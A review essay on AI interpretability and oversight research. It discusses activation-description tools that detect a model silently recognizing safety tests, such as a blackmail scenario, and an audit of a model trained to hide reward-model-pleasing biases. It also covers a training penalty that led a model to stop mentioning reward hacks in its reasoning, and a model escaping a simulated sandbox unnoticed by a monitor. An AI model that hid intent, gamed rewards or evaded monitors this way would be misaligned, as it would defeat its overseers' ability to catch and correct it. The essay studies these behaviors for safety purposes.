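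The auditors also wanted to know whether the model recognized their safety tests, because a model that does may behave better in them than elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw its rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests fall to zero. The rate rose to about 8 percent when researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being in a test.

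It is easy to spot when a model writes that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases in which a model suspects a test but does not say so. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail the engineer. In the example they present, the model declined and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

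To measure how common this was, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each, and had an AI grader check the descriptions for signs that the model recognized a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs. Most of the rates in this table come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. The rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, comes from the paper.

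| What the model was doing | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Solving coding problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark | 26% |
| Coding in a test of whether it takes destructive actions | 16% |
| Working with Anthropic staff in Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Talking with users who let Anthropic train on their data | under 1% |

The model never mentioned a test in the destructive coding transcripts. The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Both flagged Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

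One description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so even rare false alarms would add up. If each description independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a false alarm, the method would flag about 5 percent of transcripts in which the model had not recognized a test ($1 - 0.999^{50}$). The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least there. They could be more common on exam questions, because a description that only notes the exam format can look like recognition of a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that telling the two apart was the hardest part of building the grader, though the grader agreed with two of them on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

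The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect its beliefs. When they rewrote the questions to resemble real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise. The rewriting also removed the exam format, so the grader may have been reacting to format. In a better test, they left the questions unchanged and strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being in a test. The rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations.

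These results support comparisons between conditions, but not the percentages themselves. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test. The method can evidently miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, so a low rate is weak evidence that a model has not recognized a test.

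### Finding an implanted motive

To learn whether the descriptions help an auditor, researchers need a model whose hidden motive they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who had planted such a motive in it. They first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and a more harmful one was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. This is a form of sycophancy toward the reward model instead of the user.

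An auditor could talk to this model and, depending on the condition, also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a search of the training data. To win, the auditor had to establish in the final report that the model knew about the biases of reward models as a documented phenomenon, not just that it put chocolate in recipes. That knowledge connects the chocolate to the missing medical advice.

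Without access to the training data, auditors won 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read a description that linked the behavior to "known reward model biases." Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

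These auditors were AI agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their own on 22 reports. The success rates from 2026 therefore measure how well one model uses text that another model wrote. According to Nanda and colleagues, the auditors in the original experiment by Marks and colleagues were other researchers who did not know the hidden goal. People also read the descriptions in the 2026 case studies, such as the one about Russian answers, but nobody scored those readers.

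The new tool improved the auditors' results, but they still failed at least 85 percent of the time. Repeating the audit would help. At a win rate of 12 percent per run, ten independent runs would produce at least one winning report about 72 percent of the time, but someone would then have to recognize it. The win rate also does not measure how many of the losing reports confidently named a wrong motive, which would matter a great deal to the person reading them.

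How much the descriptions helped also depended on which training data the auditors could search. When auditors could search only the pretraining text, which included the fake documents, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions helped auditors who could search all the training data, because these auditors tended to look in the wrong part of it. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that auditors found. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not the reward model, and an auditor who does not know a model's motive would not know which layer to read.

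Two features of the setup make the result harder to interpret. The researchers changed an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is the kind their tool provides. They had good reason to, since the old rubric undervalued such evidence. Also, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. It might mention the study because the activation encodes it or because the information is stored in the verbalizer's own weights. Either would help an auditor looking for a secret, but only the first would faithfully explain why the model put chocolate in a particular recipe.

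### Two laboratories change course

The method belongs to a field called mechanistic interpretability, although by one common definition it isn't mechanistic. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who introduced it in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. At the time, most interpretability research dealt with image models and highlighted the pixels that mattered most to an output, much as Marvin's explanations highlighted words in beer reviews. Olah wanted a name for the more ambitious goal of working out the algorithm inside the network, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

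Saphra and Wiegreffe find that the term "mechanistic" now has four meanings. In the strictest sense, research is mechanistic only if it identifies the causes inside a model that turn an input into an output. In a looser sense, any study of a model's internals is mechanistic. The term can also refer to all work from one community with close ties to AI alignment, or to all research on interpreting AI. When that community moved from images to language around 2021, it did not engage with the language researchers who were already pursuing similar goals, and it often rediscovered their results. Human-centered AI and alignment researchers have also failed to read each other's work.

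Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a "non-mechanistic method" because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. A few years earlier, this might have been a serious objection, but by 2026 two leading laboratories had become more interested in whether a tool helps with a practical problem.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, partly because progress had disappointed them, and turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task with a measurable result that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Their experience with sparse autoencoders had persuaded them to change. For much of 2024 they judged these tools largely by how accurately the tools reconstructed activations,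 but they couldn't tell from a better score what the tools were good for. They learned far more by trying them on actual tasks.

The same caution applies to natural language autoencoders, which also learn by reconstruction. A reconstruction score of 0.7 gives an auditor very little basis for deciding whether to believe a paragraph the autoencoder writes. Auditing a model with an implanted motive is much more informative, and Nanda and colleagues name the original version of that audit as a good example of such a task.

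Other researchers think the pragmatic turn gives up too much. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that a focus on measurable results displaces understanding, and gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that achieves neither. It objects that nobody can trace the text to part of an activation, and that the verbalizer can invent the thoughts an auditor hopes to monitor. The first point is correct, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both. But the success of the agents that had no training data is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool doesn't help with any task. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire also rejects the pessimism behind the turn, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026),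 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that reading neurons directly also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. If this result holds up, auditors may have an alternative that doesn't rely on text from a second model.

Lindsey (December 2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now favors work likely to improve safety within about 18 months over a full account of how networks function. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they do. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, for example by directing cyberattacks at real people and systems and by trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey sees a growing need to investigate such incidents and to provide "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment."

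Communication with the public adds a kind of reader the May paper did not consider. An Anthropic researcher who doubts a description can check the transcript, search the training data or run another experiment, but a journalist or legislator who reads an excerpt in an incident report usually cannot.

### How do people read the descriptions?

A human-centered AI researcher would worry about both this reader and the professional auditor. In the experiments of Bansal and of Kim, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The descriptions can persuade people in the same way, and they seem unusually authoritative because they appear to report what a model was privately thinking. Anthropic's summary encourages that reading with its subtitle, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text," and a caption in which a description "reveals" the model's suspicions. The paper is more careful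 and calls a model's underlying beliefs unobservable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to be skeptical of the explanations, to read them for themes instead of details, and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens. In their tests, broad claims and recurring claims were more often true. But they could test only claims about the text the model was reading, which can be checked against the text itself. They had no way to check claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones auditors care about.

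The paper measures how often the descriptions are wrong but reports no study of how human readers respond to the errors. Two of the researchers graded descriptions and reports by hand, but they did so to check an AI grader, and they already knew the tool's weaknesses. The paper's review of earlier work covers other ways of translating between activations and text, but not research on how people respond to explanations. The audit experiment with altered explanations, proposed at the end of the previous section, would suit these descriptions well. Researchers could also use it to test whether people who know the rule about recurring claims follow it under time pressure.

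Such a study should come before any effort to make the text more pleasant to read. The writing gets worse as training goes on, and descriptions often contain contradictory claims. Rewriting the descriptions as coherent prose removed information and, as the researchers had expected, substantially lowered the reconstruction score. Contradictions can also serve as a warning to human readers. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A polished description might therefore contain less of what the activation encodes and be easier to believe.

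The descriptions are also impractical for reading whole transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Someone has to choose which passages to examine, and that person's first guess about what went wrong will influence what they find. According to the paper, a model may also hold some information in a form it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior. A reader who assumes a description is complete would not look for that information.

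Human-centered researchers could borrow the method of training a known motive into a model. In their experiments on AI advice, they know whether the AI's answer is right, but rarely why the AI gave it. They can therefore measure whether an explanation improves decisions, but not whether it leaves people with a correct idea of the system. Knowing the motive would let them measure both.

For the hospital, researchers could train one assistant to repeat whatever dose the physician suggests and another to ignore kidney function. If a physician asked about a patient with poor kidney function and suggested the full adult dose, both assistants would recommend that same wrong dose, and both could justify it by citing the patient's weight. Each physician in the study would see one of the assistants with one of several kinds of explanation, then predict what it would recommend if the suggested dose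 had been lower. The first assistant would lower its recommendation, but the second would not. If physicians predicted no better with an explanation than without one, they would have learned nothing from it about why the assistant made the error, however helpful they found it. Implanted causes may be simpler than those that arise in ordinary training, and Anthropic calls its hidden motive a toy model of misalignment. But an explanation that fails on a simple implanted cause is unlikely to do better on a real one.

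## PatchLens: interpretability tools given to non-experts

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without training in machine learning try two mechanistic interpretability techniques. In the main study, participants used it on a model with 70 billion parameters. The tool shows single words that it gets from the model's own components, whereas natural language autoencoders need a second model to describe an activation in prose. Users can also change the model's internal state to test what the single words mean.

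### Reading a state and moving it

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one activation for every token, and each layer revises the activations it receives. After the last layer, a final step converts the activation into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The first technique, logit lens, applies this final step early. If $h_i^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and position $i$, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses in its final step, then in outline

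$$p_i^l = \text{softmax}(W_U h_i^l)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These show which tokens the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer.

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the state at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. In this kind of model, the state at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the model has linked the tower to its location without using the words "is in the city of".

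This doesn't prove that the model uses the link to answer. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high in the middle layers, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top words. The second technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses the link. The learner also runs "The Colosseum is in the city of," which the model completes with "Rome." Then the learner drags the layer-20 state at "Tower" onto the layer-20 state at "um," the last piece of "Colosseum." The model runs the Colosseum prompt again with only this activation replaced. Later layers and positions read from the replaced state, and the model answers "Paris."

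Since nothing else changed, the replaced activation caused the new answer. But the experiment covers only one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, so it doesn't show that the model stores the location only there, or that the same spot matters for other landmarks. Researchers repeat such tests over many layers, positions and prompts before drawing a general conclusion.

### What blocked the philosophy students

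Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student looked for gender stereotypes with a prompt that paired "actor" with "actress" and left a blank after "pilot." "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the model's final prediction was "co," presumably the start of "copilot." The student did not know how to draw a conclusion about the model's general behavior from this result.

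Code was an obstacle even when a student's question was simple. The charts were also an obstacle, because researchers usually display logit lens results as heatmaps, and 10 of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps. Designing an experiment was harder still. Logit lens works best when the next token is a single predictable word, which rules out most ordinary sentences, and even a stray space at the end of a prompt can change the result. One student produced too many charts to read in the session.

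The students also found the results hard to judge. Several said they trusted the technique because of the people running the workshop rather than anything in its output. The students who were most confident at the start that they could explain how language models work ended up less sure. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, which is plausible, though the group was very small.

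Several students had asked for a way to test whether the model uses what logit lens reveals, so the designers of PatchLens added activation patching. When a patch leaves the model's answer unchanged, the activation may not matter, the prompts may be badly matched, or the tool may be broken. Experts have ways to tell these apart, but beginners usually do not, and outsiders asked to audit a model would probably have the same trouble. PatchLens therefore starts people on examples that its designers have checked, and displays the model's internal states as a grid of readable words.

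### The comparison with Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used interactive tool for learning how language models are built. It runs GPT-2, a small older model, in the browser. Learners can type in text, follow it through the model's parts, and adjust settings such as how randomly the model picks the next token. More than 490,000 people have used it. In a study of 90 non-experts, its users answered 73 percent of quiz questions correctly, significantly more than people who read a blog post or watched a video. But the people who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did.

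The new study randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to one of the two tools. Afterward they answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how chatbots produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 (average) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 (average) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
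| Mental demand from 0 to 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the tool | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background | 9% | 45% |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. These data are consistent with a sizable advantage for Transformer Explainer, no difference, or a very small advantage for PatchLens. They rule out a large advantage for PatchLens but do not show that the tools teach equally well.

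The study was too small to settle the matter. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 2.2 questions. Detecting a difference of one question with the same probability would have taken roughly 300 people, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

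Other researchers are less careful with such results. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a website that adds AI-written explanations to interpretability charts. They found no significant correlation between people's experience with language models and their comprehension, and took this as a sign that the site lowered barriers for beginners. A study can easily miss a real correlation, so this is weak evidence unless the estimate is precise enough to rule out a strong one.

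Lincroft and colleagues attribute their inconclusive result partly to the test. One question asked whether examples in a prompt change the model's "weights," a word that PatchLens's tutorial never uses, so a learner might understand the idea and still answer incorrectly. The criticism is fair, but with that question excluded, PatchLens users were still 0.91 questions behind the Transformer Explainer group. That group had also started out more interested in AI, but adjusting for two of the three differences the researchers noticed between the groups made the gap slightly larger. Because nobody took the test before using a tool, the study cannot show how much either group learned.

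The difference in prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many of the PatchLens prompts kept the form of a question from the tutorial and changed its content. The tutorial shows that a model has access only to what is in its prompt by having it complete "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is." One participant tried the same thing with a favorite pet, and also asked for "my mother's name," supposedly given the day before. The tools' designs explain some of the difference, since PatchLens's tutorial suggests that learners try a prompt of their own, and Transformer Explainer displays an example even if the learner types nothing. Still, both tools accepted any text, so letting learners enter their own prompts was evidently not enough to get them to explore.

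PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand, the only one of the four experience ratings that clearly differed between the groups. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the difficulty came from the interface, not the subject. The comments only partly support this. PatchLens teaches far fewer technical terms, so its users had less jargon to complain about. 38 percent of them had trouble understanding what the display meant, compared with 24 percent of the other group. Because the display consists of a model's layers and positions, this trouble is hard to separate from trouble understanding the model.

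Lower demand did not come with more accurate self-assessment either. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, but answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the other group's 67 percent. One of their weakest topics was the difference between a confident model and a correct one. A question on this topic asked what a chatbot produces when asked why it gave an answer. The correct choice was new text that may sound plausible but is not a record of the chatbot's internal steps.

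### Who the existing tools serve

PatchLens is unusual in combining this audience with this purpose. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, classify tools for working with a model's internals along four dimensions:

- **Interaction:** whether people inspect the internals, steer them by degrees, or make precise edits.
- **Target:** whether they work with activations, components, circuits (small parts of the network that produce a behavior) or parameters.
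- **Referent:** whether the target stands for a concept, a computation, information about the user, or a behavior of the model.
- **Purpose:** whether the aim is to understand the model, make sense of something else, support a decision, audit, or control the model.

Huang and colleagues place 11 existing interfaces in this scheme, and only three serve lay users. One lets people see and change what a chatbot has inferred about their demographic background. The other two display a chatbot's personality traits to help people anticipate its behavior. Most of the rest serve auditors and researchers. The proportion means little, because the list only gives examples and two of the three lay tools come from a team that shares members with Huang's. The purposes of the lay tools are more informative, since none is mainly meant to teach people how a model works. PatchLens, which is not on the list,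 would count as a tool that teaches this by letting people inspect and edit activations.

The scheme describes what a tool allows, but not whether people draw correct conclusions from it. PatchLens and an expert's patching program would be in nearly the same place in the scheme, even though a beginner who runs one patch can justify very different claims from an expert who runs thousands.

### Do lay people need to see inside a model?

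*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson et al., 2026) argues that looking inside a model cannot be an everyday way for people to understand it. The paper imagines a clinic that decides whether a patient with chest pain needs to see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised blood marker adds 1 and age over 65 adds 0.5, while a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points go to the specialist. A nurse whose patient has 1.5 points knows that a raised blood marker would bring the total to 2.5 and change the decision. When asked what would change its advice, a chatbot answers that it depends on the overall picture.

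On this view, people need something they can change with a predictable effect, which mechanistic interpretability rarely provides. According to Pafla and colleagues, one leading method yields interpretable diagrams for only about 35 percent of prompts, and researchers must group and name the parts by hand. They may then mistake their own categories for the model's. However, Pafla and colleagues rely on invented scenes, and the apartment experiments described earlier complicate the case for simple rules, because in most of them, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting a badly wrong price.

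People can answer many everyday questions about a model without seeing its internals. The physician who suggested the full antibiotic dose could ask again, suggesting a lower dose or without suggesting one, and repeat each version a few times to allow for chance. This would show whether the suggestion influences the recommendation. Activation patching could show where in the model the suggestion takes effect, which is useful to an engineer but helps the patient little.

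Internals have more to offer when a change in the model does not show in its text. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a display for this situation. To measure sycophancy, for example, they subtracted the model's average activation when it was honest from its average when it was sycophantic. The display shows how far the current activation $a$ points along the resulting direction $v$:

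$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

In a study of 246 people, those who saw such scores judged the chatbot's traits more accurately, by about a third of a standard deviation, and a display that updated during the chat worked better than a fixed one. But the researchers measured accuracy against the same scores that the display was based on, so the result shows that people can read and remember the display. It doesn't necessarily show that they understood the chatbot's behavior better. The sycophancy score also responded weakly. Messages written to make the standard assistant sycophantic raised it by only 0.06, while messages written to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. A physician could not safely use a low sycophancy score to rule out that the assistant was just agreeing.

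Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested an earlier version with 80 people in *Neural Transparency*. Users misjudged 11 of 15 traits of chatbots they had designed themselves, so they needed help. People who saw the display reported more trust in their chatbot than those who did not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but they designed similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behavior. A display that makes people trust a system more without helping them find its faults could increase overreliance.

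Few users seem to be asking for such displays. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks that chatbot users reported, only 1.23 percent of the reports concerned opaque systems or outputs, and some users preferred a short summary to the full reasoning. Huang and colleagues, who want more tools for lay people, note that these users generally prefer signs of a model's confidence and context to its internals. People rarely report a problem they cannot see, so low demand does not prove low need. Still, it is a reason to show the physician a tested warning before a grid of activations.

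Education is a better reason to give non-experts access to these tools. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) warns that opaque technology can deepen social divides, and proposes that models teach people how models work, adapting to each learner. An alignment researcher would object that such teaching depends on the model's honesty. PatchLens has the advantage of letting learners test a claim by changing the model and watching the result.

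It is unclear whether such lessons change how people use chatbots. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In a study by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson on how a model works did not stop students from accepting wrong advice, and made them ignore more of the right advice. In a study by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's responses. The PatchLens paper cites work from both communities, including the 2020 post on the forum LessWrong that introduced logit lens and HCI research on how people misread explanations. But it does not cite the experiments of Bansal or Buçinca on AI advice, whose methods could show whether using PatchLens helps people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

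## Written reasoning: one text read by users and by safety monitors

Users can read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer, without a tool like PatchLens. They read it to decide whether to believe the answer, and safety teams read it for signs of misbehavior. If a developer makes the text more reassuring for users, it may contain less of the evidence safety teams need.

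Suppose the hospital assistant writes in its reasoning that weak kidneys normally call for a lower dose, but that it will confirm the full dose because the physician seems to have settled on it. A physician who reads this will probably check the dose, and a safety team will recognize sycophancy, so an honest text serves both. Their needs begin to conflict if the developer asks users to rate the reasoning and trains the model to write the kind they like. Users may rate this passage poorly because it is unsettling, and the model could then learn to omit it while still recommending the same dose.

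Safety teams cannot read everything, so they typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as the extent to which such monitors can catch problems in a particular system. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the things a monitor should detect, and users want to catch those too. But users and monitors may need texts of different lengths. A busy physician would rather read three lines, whereas *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

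### The penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has described a training run in which a model's written reasoning became less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the grader's tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

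| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model may use fewer such terms because it takes fewer shortcuts or because it writes about them less. The other two rows suggest the second explanation, so the first row alone could mislead readers into thinking the penalty had worked.

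A rough calculation shows how far the first figure could mislead. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number rose by 26 percent, in line with the features of its solutions. It would have left 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 of 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 percent refers to terms, not shortcuts, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. A monitor that relied on these mentions could have caught at most 89 percent of the shortcuts at the start and 64 percent at the end.

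Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it also examined the solutions. This works for code, where a shortcut often leaves traces in the program. But a recommendation of the full antibiotic dose looks the same whether the assistant copied the physician's guess or lacked knowledge about kidneys. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

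The penalty probably caused the change. In a comparable run in which the developers hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. However, the run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper whose title abbreviates "chain of thought," had already found an effect in the same direction. Models under too much of this pressure learned to hide their intent while still taking shortcuts at a significant rate. Because this is hard to detect, the paper suggests that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning and accept the drawbacks, which it calls a "monitorability tax." One drawback is that developers lose a direct way to correct bad reasoning. Google gives its own run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in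 its reasoning.

This advice conflicts with a practice that works well in HCI. Designers usually improve on-screen text by testing it on users and revising it until it works for them. If the text is a model's reasoning and the revision happens through training, the model may learn to write what users like to read without changing what it does.

### How informative the reasoning remains

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), a joint paper on monitoring written reasoning. Its subtitle calls this monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. By late 2026 there was much more evidence that it is fragile, even when nobody penalizes the reasoning.

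A model's written reasoning can become less informative if the model no longer needs to write its steps down, or if it gains more control over what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied both abilities as indirect measures of how easily a model can be monitored through its reasoning. The ability to work without written steps grew with better pretraining and some changes to the model's architecture. Control over the written reasoning could grow with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

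They judged pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and companies work hard to lower it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing their reasoning down. One plausible reason is that predicting a text well often requires working out things the text never states. If so, developers cannot easily avoid the problem, because it comes from the same progress that makes models useful.

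AISI's tests show how quickly the first ability has grown. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates. Copying a physician's guess is much easier than solving a 6-minute problem, so even the older models could probably have done it without writing anything about it.

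Written reasoning should therefore be most informative about plans too complicated for a model to work out silently. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives examples of monitoring failing even on tasks where the model needs its written steps, and notes that earlier studies of such monitoring had mixed results.

AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

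Another of its tests suggests how well monitors would do without the reasoning. AISI told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

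In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full report on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful. OpenAI's documentation for Astra acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post that quotes this passage, predicts that within a year the reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose for which OpenAI now uses it. The predicted decline is well supported, but the one-year timeline is a guess. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out, and monitors can use them as long as it does.

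### What readers get from the text

Users can misread reasoning even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning led to later ones. They took the reasoning of two open models on school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write the next part again. If the meaning of a later sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of it. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions each, choosing which one of four sentences had caused a later one.

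Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40 percent of the time.

One question was about a man who runs 60-meter sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the obvious choice was an earlier sentence that gave the same distance. Deleting that earlier sentence changed nothing, probably because the problem also stated the distance. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did make a difference.

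The example also shows the limits of the test. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find," and it may have mentioned the 60 meters soon after. The participants may have understood the argument and failed only to predict the wording of the next line. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people cannot spot a bad argument, but it does show that they should not treat the text as a record of causes. A person reviewing the text for a safety team could make the same mistake. A monitor that looks for an open statement of intent depends less on tracing causes. Levy and colleagues know the safety research and cite the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

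Deciding whether to believe an answer is closer to what users do. The exam study by Palod and colleagues, discussed earlier for its two-sided explanations, also compared full reasoning with a summary. Its accuracy figures imply the following rates.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
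| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them, but their data suggest that the full text may have informed them somewhat. It raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, so people who saw it were better at telling the two apart than people who saw the answer alone. However, each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgments, and the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 10, so it could easily be due to chance. The summary made little difference either way.

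Participants rated the full reasoning and the summary as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model reached its answer. Both seemed most useful to people already somewhat familiar with the problem, while people who could not solve it did better with arguments for and against the answer. A physician might therefore get more from the assistant's reasoning than a patient would.

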